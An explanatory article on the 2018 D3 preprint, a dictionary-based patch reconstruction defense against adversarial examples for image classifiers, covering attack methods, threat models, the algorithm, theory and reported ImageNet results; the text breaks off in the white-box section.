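# "Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks" (2018): how the defense works and how to judge it

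## The preprint and the problem it addressed

"Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks" is a 2018 preprint by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Ashish Shrivastava and Oncel Tuzel, who worked at Apple and at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. They propose a way to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Their method, D3, cuts an image into patches, rebuilds each patch from a few stored clean ones and passes the recombined image to the classifier. They submitted the paper for publication on 9 February 2018, posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 19 February and revised it in April 2019.

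Moosavi-Dezfooli, then a doctoral student at EPFL, was already known for his attacks on classifiers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave a quick way to find nearly the smallest change that fools a network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single noise pattern can fool a network on most images. He has since developed other attacks, including SuperDeepFool in 2024, with Abdollahpoorrostam and Mahed Abroshan. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), presented at ICLR, addressed attackers who face a higher penalty for some queries than for others, such as images that a content filter catches.

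### Adversarial examples and how to find them

The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They used numerical optimization to look for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, an early deep image network, switch from the correct label to a wrong one of their choosing. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

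These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. An adversarial change about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. In their MNIST tests, the share that did ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

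Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up across many pixels. If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values x, adding a change η to the image shifts the sum by w·η. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can increase the sum most by raising values with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the sum then shifts by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the shift can be large even when ε is tiny. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its effect grows only with the square root of n, which here makes it a few hundred times weaker.

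Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though more complicated than a weighted sum, is close enough to linear near an image for the same reasoning to work. The gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) takes the place of the weights. For each pixel, it gives the direction of change that increases the error and how steeply the error rises. Backpropagation, the routine used to train the network, computes the whole gradient in a single pass. Anyone who has the network's weights can therefore work out which small pixel changes would most increase the error, unless something in the pipeline interferes with the calculation.

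The D3 authors tested their defense with four attacks, and all four use this map.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes an image x in one step to x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image. It takes little computation but is coarse, because it changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, without testing whether a smaller change would be enough.

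DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, so a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary with each other class. It moves the image to the nearest boundary, then repeats the calculation from there until the predicted label changes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search in many small steps for the change δ that minimizes ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x+δ), where f measures how far the network still is from the wrong answer and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The search takes more computation than FGSM but is generally more powerful, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the stronger benchmark for defenses.

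A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. The algorithm goes through a set of images, and for each one whose predicted label the pattern doesn't yet change, it finds the extra adjustment needed, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to the permitted size. With a cap of 10 grey levels per pixel, the patterns changed the predicted labels of roughly 78% to 94% of unseen images on six ImageNet networks.

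Carlini and Wagner built their attack partly to show that resisting existing attacks doesn't prove a defense is robust, which matters for judging D3. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images. The adversarial examples had been there all along, and the earlier attacks had missed them because of their own flaws. An attack can therefore only put an upper bound on robustness. If a defended classifier keeps 60% accuracy under some attack, its accuracy against the worst possible noise of that size is 60% or lower, and how much lower depends on how good the attack was.

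### What the attacker knows

How good an attack can be depends in turn on what the attacker has to work with. The preprint distinguishes three settings:

- In the black-box setting the attacker knows neither the network's weights nor the defense. The authors computed the noise on a separate copy of the same architecture (ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network) and relied on the tendency of adversarial examples to carry over from one network to another.
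- In the grey-box setting the attacker has the weights but does not know about the defense, and so computes noise for the bare network.
- In the white-box setting the attacker has the weights and knows the defense.

"Black-box" also commonly refers to query attacks, which the preprint's black-box setting does not cover. This distinction matters when defending a deployed system. In a query attack, the attacker also lacks the weights but can send images to the running system, defense included, and see the labels it returns. The attacker uses those labels to estimate which way to change the image, without differentiating anything. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget*, an earlier version of the cost-asymmetry paper, that the first such attack needed over 100,000 queries per image on large datasets, and that later ones cut this number by a factor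 of ten to a thousand.

The grey-box setting is also an easier test for a defense than it may sound, because it gives the attacker the whole network but assumes that the defense stays secret. Guo, Rana and colleagues use the term in the same sense in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017), the preprint's main point of comparison. They also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. By that standard, the grey-box results are useful mainly for comparing defenses with each other, and any claim of security has to rest on the white-box results.

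### How much noise

The preprint also fixes how far the attacker may go. Write the clean image as a long list of pixel values x and the change as a list v of the same length. The authors set

‖v‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ = 0.06,

where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length: square the entries, add them up and take the square root. Because both lists have the same number of entries, the ratio of their lengths is also the ratio of their root-mean-square values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root mean square of 0.5. The root-mean-square change is then 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, or about 8 of 255 grey levels.

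The 0.5 is realistic for photographs. In the universal-perturbations paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the average length of an ImageNet validation image as about 50,000 on the 0–255 scale. Dividing that by the square root of 150,528 gives roughly 129, about half of 255.

A change of eight grey levels is slight to the eye but large for an adversarial attack. With DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, with average relative changes of 0.0027 and 0.0019, so the preprint's allowance is between 20 and 30 times what it took to fool an undefended network of that period. FGSM is less efficient and needed 0.035 and 0.047 to fool 90% of images on the same two networks, which is still within the allowance. The universal patterns, in the version that caps Euclidean length, came to about 0.04.

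An attack like DeepFool needs much less noise than the allowance permits, so the difficulty of the test depends on how the attack uses the rest. Guo and colleagues, who also tested at 0.06, enlarged DeepFool's steps and multiplied the Carlini–Wagner noise by a constant until it reached the target size. Searching for the most damaging change of that size would be a harder test than enlarging a change designed to be small. The measure of size is also only a proxy for what people can see, and Carlini and Wagner point out that no distance of this kind captures human perception perfectly.

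### What the authors wanted, and what else was on offer

The preprint has three aims for its defense. The defense should need no training on adversarial examples, so that it does not depend on guessing the attack in advance. It should also contain a non-differentiable step and work on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

The middle aim follows from attackers' use of gradients. Picking the most similar patch from a store is non-differentiable, because a small change to the input usually leaves the choice the same, while a slightly larger one can switch it to another patch. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice switches, so backpropagating through this step doesn't show the attacker how to change the input.

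The defense was designed to avoid adversarial examples in training, as a reaction to adversarial training, the most direct remedy at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version, and generated new adversarial versions as the network changed. On MNIST this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped (86.2% or 90.4% error, depending on the kind of noise), so the adversarial direction was what mattered. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

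Moosavi-Dezfooli had himself found this approach to be limited. In the universal-perturbations paper, he and his colleagues trained a network for five extra passes through data that included ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The new pattern still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the extra training.

Guo and colleagues reported a starker case when they attacked a network that Florian Tramèr and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples generated from more than one model. At the 0.06 noise level, the network classified 69% of images correctly under FGSM and 1.8% under DeepFool. This is good evidence that training on a one-step attack does not protect against iterative ones, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general, because a defender could train on a stronger attack.

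Guo and colleagues' own proposal was to transform the image and leave the attack out of training altogether. They trained the classifier on transformed clean images so that it would cope with the side effects. Three of their transformations matter here:

- Cropping averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, each scaled back up to full size, so that the noise no longer sits at the position and scale for which the attacker designed it.
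- Total variation minimization keeps a random selection of the pixels and rebuilds the rest as the smoothest image consistent with them, which tends to wipe out fine-grained noise.
- Image quilting replaces each small patch (5 by 5 pixels) with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches, chosen at random from the ten nearest matches in the stronger version, and joins the patches along seams that hide the edges.

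In grey-box tests, networks with these defenses classified up to about half of the attacked images correctly. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and randomized. They noted that a median filter is probably a weak remedy because an attacker can backpropagate through it. D3 adopts non-differentiability as a design aim and adds randomization for the white-box setting.

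Quilting is the defense most similar to D3. Both rebuild the image from clean material, but D3 combines several stored patches to rebuild each patch of the image. Guo and colleagues argued for quilting by pointing out that its output contains only pixels the attacker never touched. However, the attacker can still influence which clean patches the algorithm selects, and attacks designed for these defenses later defeated them. D3's robustness therefore depends heavily on whether it selects the same stored patches for a clean patch and its attacked version.

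## How the defense cleans an image, and what each setting costs

D3 stores patches in sets called dictionaries. Each stored patch is scaled to length 1 and called an atom. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use κ dictionaries of η atoms each and rebuild each image patch from κ atoms, one from each dictionary. They call κ the sparsity, so a "higher sparsity" in the preprint means more atoms per patch and a more detailed image.

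### Building the dictionaries

The first dictionary starts empty. The algorithm takes a random training image and computes its saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output (the size of the gradient at that pixel). It then draws a patch at random, favouring salient areas. On ImageNet, favouring these areas raised classification accuracy by 4% compared with drawing patches from anywhere in the image.

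The algorithm keeps the patch only if it differs enough from the atoms already stored. It finds the atom a closest in direction to the patch s and subtracts the part of s that lies along a, leaving s − (s·a)a. If this remainder is longer than ε times the length of s, with ε = 0.85, the patch joins the dictionary. The remainder's length divided by the length of s is the sine of the angle between s and a, so any two atoms in the dictionary are at least about 58° apart. Sampling continues until the dictionary holds η atoms.

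The algorithm builds the second dictionary from residuals, the parts of patches that the first dictionary's atoms fail to capture. It draws new patches in the same way, rebuilds each with an atom from the first dictionary, and subtracts the result from the patch. Residuals that pass the same 58° test become atoms. The algorithm builds the third dictionary from what the first two leave over, and so on up to the κ-th.

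Separate dictionaries are worth using because residuals don't look much like ordinary patches. With κ = 2, switching from a single shared dictionary of original patches to separate dictionaries raised the share of patches that came out the same with and without noise from 0.80 to 0.88, and raised reconstruction quality from 0.81 to 0.83.

### Rebuilding an image

At run time the defense works as follows:

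1. Cut the image into square patches of P by P pixels that overlap by 75%. With P = 16 the window moves four pixels at a time, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16 patches.
2. Take the dot product of the patch with every atom in the first dictionary and choose the atom with the largest absolute value. Multiply that atom by its dot product, add the result to the output and subtract it from the patch.
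3. Repeat step 2 on the remainder with the second dictionary, then the third, until κ atoms are in use.
4. Put the rebuilt patches back in place and average the pixels where they overlap.

Steps 2 and 3 are a variant of matching pursuit, a greedy method from 1993 that draws on the same dictionary in every round. The result goes to a ResNet-50 trained first on ordinary images and then fine-tuned on clean images processed by D3. The fine-tuning matters because the defense changes the image a good deal. A reconstruction quality of 0.83 means an error of 17% of the image's length as a vector, nearly three times the 6% that the attacker is allowed in the preprint.

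To defend against attackers who have the dictionaries, D3 adds two random steps. For each patch, it considers only a random fifth of the atoms, then picks at random between the two best matches. D3 uses both steps in training and at test time, and clean accuracy falls by about one percentage point. The randomness is meant to keep the attacker from knowing exactly which atoms D3 will use, though an attack can average over many random draws.

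### A four-pixel example

Take a patch of four pixels, (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2), and let κ = 2. The first dictionary contains (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and the second contains (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. (The first two atoms are only 45° apart, so the real algorithm would have rejected one of them.)

The dot products with the first dictionary are 1.13 and 1.00, so D3 selects the first atom, which contributes (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0) and leaves a residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.2). The dot products with the second dictionary are 0.14 and 0.28, so D3 selects the second atom and adds (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2). The output is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The small difference between the first two pixels is lost because D3 used only two atoms.

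If we now add the noise (0.05, −0.05, 0.03, −0.03), D3 picks the same atoms with the same weights, and the output is again exactly (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The noise disappears because it is perpendicular to both chosen atoms.

The noise (0.05, 0.05, 0, 0) is smaller, about 6% of the patch's length, but D3 removes none of it. D3 still picks the same atoms and gives the first one a larger weight, so the output becomes (0.85, 0.85, 0.2, 0.2). This noise lies along an atom, so D3 can't separate it from image content.

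The defense can also amplify noise. Adding noise of (0.08, −0.08, −0.03, −0.03) makes the other atom in the second dictionary the better match, which changes the output to (0.98, 0.62, 0, 0). The noise has a length of 0.12, but it moves the output by 0.38.

Random noise mostly behaves like the first case. In a patch of 256 pixels, only about 4/256 of the noise's squared length falls along any four given atoms, so the noise shrinks to roughly an eighth of its length as long as it doesn't change which atoms are chosen. An attacker who knows the atoms can aim for the other two cases. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, saw this contrast in a related design, a ResNet-18 with its convolutional layers replaced by sparse-coding layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tuned version was 33% accurate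 under the heaviest random noise they tried and 0.13% accurate under an attack adapted to the network.

D3 keeps the weights, which preserves more of the image but also more of the noise. One possible remedy is to discard them. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) also match patches against a dictionary, but they keep only the sign of each large coefficient so that noise cannot change its size. In the example above, (0.05, 0.05, 0, 0) would then have no effect, and the attacker would have to push a coefficient across a threshold instead. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85% accuracy on clean images, compared with 93% for an undefended one, and 37% under an attack they had adapted to it.

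### Choosing the settings

Testing a setting properly means building new dictionaries and fine-tuning the network again. To save time, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues relied on two quicker measures. They computed these on 500 random images and found them highly correlated with the classifier's robustness and accuracy.

The matching rate is a proxy for robustness. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the patches of a clean image, p̂₁, …, p̂ₙ the corresponding patches of the attacked image, and T the D3 transformation applied to one patch. The matching rate is the share of patches for which every pixel of T(pⱼ) is within a tolerance δ of the same pixel of T(p̂ⱼ), averaged over images. The reconstruction error is a proxy for the loss of accuracy on clean images, and is the average of ‖x − T(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. The paper usually reports 1 minus this error as the reconstruction quality.

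Almost every setting trades one measure against the other:

| Raising this setting | Robustness | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| κ, atoms per patch | Matching rate falls | Better reconstruction |
| η, atoms per dictionary | Generally falls | Better reconstruction |
| P, patch size (8 to 32 tried) | Matching rate rises | Worse reconstruction |
| ε, minimum difference between atoms | Matching rate rises | Worse reconstruction |

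With few atoms per patch, too little of the picture is left for the network to classify attacked images correctly, but with many, D3 starts to rebuild the noise as well. Against DeepFool, the best value was κ = 4 atoms per patch. That result comes from tests with an overlap of only 8 pixels, chosen to save computation, so the best value at the full 12-pixel overlap might be slightly different.

The same trade-off appears with much simpler filters. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) reduced each image to between 100 and 200 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which a dataset varies most. On photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, keeping more directions improved clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*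 rejects this method for ImageNet because PCA removes fine detail that a classifier needs to tell 1,000 classes apart.

A larger dictionary offers closer matches, but its atoms are on average closer together, so less noise is enough to switch a patch's match from one atom to another. Making D3 more robust lowers clean accuracy modestly. With κ = 5, going from 40,000 atoms per dictionary to 10,000 reduced clean accuracy from 71.8% to 70.8%, and going from five atoms per patch to four reduced it further to 69.0%. The paper recommends keeping ε high because this helps robustness more than it hurts accuracy. However, a high ε makes a large dictionary harder to fill, since each new patch has to be at least 58° away from every patch already stored.

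D3 also appears to need a lot of computation, based on a rough count. One dot product with a 16 by 16 atom takes 256 multiplications. With κ = 4 and η = 10,000, that comes to about 10 million per patch. A 224 by 224 colour channel has 53 × 53 = 2,809 overlapping patches, so D3 needs about 29 billion multiplications per channel, and 144 billion at κ = 5 and η = 40,000. A ResNet-50 needs only about 4 billion to classify the whole image. Cutting the overlap to 8 pixels leaves 729 patches, which is consistent with the fourfold speed-up reported in the paper.

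### The theoretical motive

The case for rebuilding patches from so few atoms rests on a theorem that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). If an attacker's noise has to be a combination of m fixed patterns that span a random m-dimensional subspace, the attacker needs about √(d/m) times as much noise as when they can change all d pixel values freely.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why. Let g be the correct class's lead in score and w the difference between the two classes' weights. An unrestricted attacker moves the image straight along w and needs noise of length g/‖w‖. An attacker confined to a subspace can use only the part of w that lies inside it. A random m-dimensional subspace contains on average m/d of the squared length of w, so that part has a length of about √(m/d)·‖w‖, and the attacker needs noise about √(d/m) times as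 long.

Fawzi and colleagues prove nearly the same result for networks whose boundaries between pairs of classes are flat enough. In experiments on two ImageNet networks with m = d/64, the noise required was on average 1.03 times the prediction. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues later found the same scaling on a ResNet-50 in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023).

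D3 fits this description as long as the noise is too small to change which atoms D3 chooses. The output for each patch can then vary in only κ directions, while the original patch could vary in P². For patches that do not overlap, m is κd/P² and the theorem gives a factor of P/√κ, which is 8 when P = 16 and κ = 4.

But D3's patches do overlap, and every extra patch brings its own κ directions. The preprint gives the formula only for the case without overlap. The following figures are a separate calculation from its settings, for one colour channel with d = 50,176, P = 16 and κ = 4:

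| Overlap | Patches | Largest possible m | m/d | √(d/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 784 | 1.6% | 8.0 |
| 8 pixels | 729 | 2,916 | 5.8% | 4.1 |
| 12 pixels (75%) | 2,809 | 11,236 | 22% | 2.1 |

The true m may be lower, because directions from neighbouring patches can coincide. Still, at the paper's overlap, the guaranteed part of the ideal gain is closer to 2 than to 8. Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks confined to random subspaces became much less successful only when m/d fell below about 10%.

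The bigger problem is that D3's subspaces aren't random. D3 picks the atoms that best match the image from a store of patches taken from places that matter to the classifier. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) showed that an attacker's success within a subspace depends on how much of the classifier's gradient lies inside it. A random subspace contains a share that depends only on its dimension, but one that lines up with the gradients can contain most of them with very few dimensions, so the attacker loses little.

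*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) gives an example of how large the difference can be. It confined the Carlini–Wagner attack on a ResNet-50 to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which make up 1/64 of all dimensions. The attack still succeeded on every image, and the mean squared error rose from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, which means the length of the noise vector grew by a factor of only about 1.6. For a random subspace of that size, the theorem predicts a factor of eight. Natural image patches also contain mostly low frequencies, so D3's atoms probably resemble these patterns more than random ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well the atoms align with the gradients of the fine-tuned network.

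The noise level in the preprint is 20 to 30 times what DeepFool needed against undefended networks, so even the full factor of 8 would not be enough. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a classifier can remain vulnerable when m is only 1% of d, because a change ten times as large as an invisible one may still be invisible.

### Matching rate and provable stability

Once the noise is large enough to change the choice of atoms, the theorem no longer applies and the case for D3 depends on the matching rate. That rate is an average over the noise that the authors tried, and other noise of the same size could produce a lower one. Even at a rate of 0.88, about 340 of the 2,809 patches in a channel would come out different.

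Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived a condition that covers all noise up to a given length. Their method chooses all the atoms at once, by finding the coefficients z that minimize

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the atoms, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients and λ sets the penalty for using them. At the solution, every atom in use has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual, up to sign, and no unused atom exceeds λ. The "encoder gap" τₛ is the distance by which all but s of the atoms stay below λ. If τₛ is more than twice the length of the noise, those atoms stay out of use, and the coefficients can change only by a limited amount. With a linear classifier on top, the label is then certain to stay the same if the correct class also has a large enough lead.

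D3's greedy choice has a similar margin. Noise of length ν changes a dot product with an atom by at most ν, so the best match stays the best if it leads the runner-up by more than 2ν. In the four-pixel example the leads are 0.13 and 0.14, so no noise shorter than about 0.065 can change either choice. Anyone building D3 could compute these leads for real patches, although with 10,000 atoms many of the leads are likely to be tiny. An attacker can also put all the permitted noise in one patch. The image has 196 patches' worth of pixels, so 6% of the image's length is about 84% of the length of a typical patch.

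Sulam and colleagues' certified results were modest. They used 256 atoms and 200 test images of handwritten digits, and their certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, a standard technique that classifies many noisy copies of an image. The certified noise length can never exceed λ/2, which is 0.10 in one of their models and 0.15 in the other. Raising λ raises this limit but makes the representation coarser, much as lowering κ does in D3.

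Their guarantee would be hard to extend to D3. The version they could compute requires an atom's correlations with s − 1 others to total less than 1. In their synthetic test, no two atoms had a correlation above 0.054. D3's 58° rule allows correlations up to 0.53 within a dictionary, so an atom's correlations with just two others can exceed the limit, and the rule doesn't restrict correlations between dictionaries. The last step of the proof also needs a linear classifier. D3 passes its output to a ResNet-50, whose prediction can change even if every patch keeps the same atoms and only their weights shift.

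## The reported results and how they were obtained

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their main tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. They report three settings. The first uses 40,000 atoms per dictionary and five atoms per patch, and favours accuracy on clean images. The second uses 10,000 atoms per dictionary and five per patch. The third, which is the most robust, uses 10,000 and four. For this third setting, the table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly at a noise level of 0.06, alongside its accuracy under the same attacks without a defense.

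| Attacker and defense | No attack | DeepFool | FGSM | Universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, no defense | – | 25.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 |
| Black-box, D3 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
| Grey-box, no defense | – | 9.2 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| Grey-box, D3 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| White-box, D3 with randomization | 68.2 | 34.3 | 56.9 | – |

Guo and colleagues put the accuracy of a plain ResNet-50 at about 76%, so D3 costs roughly seven points before anyone attacks it.

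The black-box and grey-box results for D3 are almost identical. Under DeepFool, giving the attacker the network's actual weights lowers an undefended network's accuracy by 16 points, but lowers D3's by only 0.4. D3's accuracy drops by another 30 points once the attack takes D3 into account. The attacker's ignorance of D3 therefore provides most of the protection in the easier tests, and hiding the weights adds little.

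The choice of setting matters mainly against DeepFool. In the grey-box test, accuracy under DeepFool rises from 57.8% to 62.3% to 64.4% as the settings get more robust, while accuracy under FGSM stays at about 67%. Under universal patterns, the setting that is most accurate on clean images is also the most accurate under attack, at 71.5%.

In the grey-box test, the undefended model keeps 6.2% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, and 9.2% under DeepFool, an iterative one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a checklist for testing defenses, treats this as a warning sign, because an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack. The model has no defense that could explain the result. A likely cause is that DeepFool's noise is designed to be small and is only then enlarged to the fixed size. If so, the DeepFool figures for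 D3 also somewhat overstate its robustness.

### Comparison with other defenses

In the black-box setting, D3 performs about as well as rival defenses. The best combination that Guo and colleagues tried on a ResNet-50 (cropping, total variation minimization and quilting) reached 67.1% accuracy under DeepFool, 66.7% under FGSM and 72.1% on clean images. D3 scores two points lower under DeepFool, slightly higher under FGSM and three points lower on clean images.

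The 2019 version adds results for a denoiser from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which scores 59.8% under DeepFool and 71.9% under FGSM. Liao and colleagues trained this denoiser, a neural network, on 210,000 images attacked with FGSM and its iterated form, which gave it an advantage against FGSM that D3 did not have.

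Their experiments also show that removing more of the pixel noise doesn't necessarily make a defense more accurate. An earlier version of the denoiser, trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel, cut the average error from 0.0437 to 0.0164 under the stronger of two noise levels. Yet accuracy was 13.8%, against 14.4% with no denoiser, because the network's layers amplified the little noise that remained. They then trained the denoiser to match the network's outputs instead. D3's matching rate and reconstruction error are also pixel measures. They helped in choosing settings with little computation, but they can't replace the accuracy figures.

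The preprint's headline claim, a 19.7% improvement over the state of the art, comes from the grey-box test. It is the difference in percentage points between D3's 64.4% under DeepFool and the 44.7% that Guo and colleagues reported for total variation minimization. Cropping did slightly better in the same column, at 44.9%, so D3's margin over the best single transformation is 19.5 points. Guo and colleagues also reported 51.5% for cropping, total variation minimization and quilting combined, a result missing from the preprint's grey-box table. D3's margin over that combination is 12.9 points.

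That is still a sizeable lead, but the rival figures come from Guo and colleagues' paper, and neither team tested both defenses with the same implementation of the attack. The 2019 table also misreports quilting's clean accuracy as 66.9%. The original figure is 69.66%, slightly above D3's 69.0%.

The comparison with Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble adversarial training (69.2% under FGSM, 1.8% under DeepFool) is less even. The adversarially trained model is a different, larger network (80.3% on clean images), and it has no hidden component, so its attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this difference in knowledge favoured their own transformations, and it also favours D3.

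### Two easier tasks

"Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks" also reports results for a classifier trained on only 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. With the most robust setting, it was 93.2% accurate on clean images and 89.7% accurate under grey-box DeepFool. In the white-box test, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 70.9%, a loss of 21 points compared with 34 for the 1,000-class task. The paper's interpretation is that D3 can remove more detail when the task is simpler. However, the settings were the same as before, and with fewer classes there are also fewer wrong labels near any image. Results for an undefended 50-class network would help separate the two effects, but the tables don't include them.

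On CIFAR-10, D3 reached 87% on clean images and 80% under FGSM, the only attack in that comparison. The figures for other defenses come from *PixelDefend* (2017), which proposed a defense that moves images towards ones that are more likely under a generative model. Only a network trained on FGSM examples beat D3 under FGSM, with 91%. In *PixelDefend*'s own results, the same network scored 0% under both DeepFool and iterated FGSM at the same noise level. Feature squeezing, which coarsens the input, scored 18% under FGSM but 75% under DeepFool. A ranking by FGSM alone is therefore very weak evidence of which defense is stronger, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack.

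In *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018) call D3 the method most similar to their own and report that it reconstructs low-resolution images, such as CIFAR-10's, poorly. They also argue that D3's dictionaries hold so many patches, tens of thousands, that some may contain high-frequency detail from which D3 can rebuild the noise. Their own defense typically learns 64 smooth filters. They had a rival method to promote, but their argument about dictionary size fits D3's own results, in which larger dictionaries did worse against DeepFool.

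### Attackers who do not know about the defense

The black-box test measures whether noise made for one ResNet-50 still fools another after D3 has processed the image. The grey-box test measures whether D3 disrupts noise made for the exact network it protects. Neither attacker knows that D3 exists, so neither test shows how hard D3 is to evade on purpose.

Carlini and Wagner had described such an attacker in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and called it a "zero-knowledge adversary". They meant it as a minimum test, to show that some defenses fail even against this attacker. Other researchers began to treat passing the test as an achievement. Liao and colleagues, for example, called their main attacks white-box but conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word.

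In response, Athalye and Carlini (2018) argued in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. Many earlier defenses already had it, so it doesn't distinguish a new one, and any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense and try to get around it. They added that even a black-box attacker, as they use the term, may know which defense is running and lack only its exact parameters. By that definition, D3's black-box test is easier to pass than it should be.

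Carlini and colleagues went further in February 2019, two months before the revision of the D3 preprint, and wrote that there is no justification for studying this attacker at all. Current practice mostly follows them. For example, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested its defense against three types of attack designed to break it and reported the result under the strongest.

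There is also a case for testing D3 against attackers who don't know everything about it. Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, which makes protection against black-box attacks more valuable, and an operator may well keep a dictionary private. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and that attackers can't extract it by querying the system. D3's dictionaries are hard to replace, because a new set means fine-tuning the network again. The random choices that D3 makes for each image are a better secret, because they are new every time. It is therefore fair to test D3 against an attacker who knows how it makes those choices but can't predict them.

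None of the tests include Carlini and Wagner's "limited-knowledge adversary", who knows the type of defense and how its owner trained it but doesn't have the trained parts. Against D3, this attacker would build dictionaries from public ImageNet images, fine-tune a second ResNet-50 and design noise for that copy. This is probably the most realistic threat to a deployed system with a secret dictionary, and the black-box figure of 64.8% doesn't cover it.

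### The white-box test

In the white-box test the attacker has the network's weights, the algorithm and the dictionaries. The defended classifier computes f(T(x)), where T is D3 and f is the network. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the image is the network's gradient at T(x) combined with the derivative of T. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues regarded T as non-differentiable, so they left its derivative out, as if T returned every image unchanged:

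∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at T(x).

The attacker runs the original image x through D3 to get the cleaned image T(x), computes the direction in which the error rises fastest at T(x), and adds noise in that direction to x. The only change needed from the grey-box attack is to compute the gradients at T(x) instead of x.

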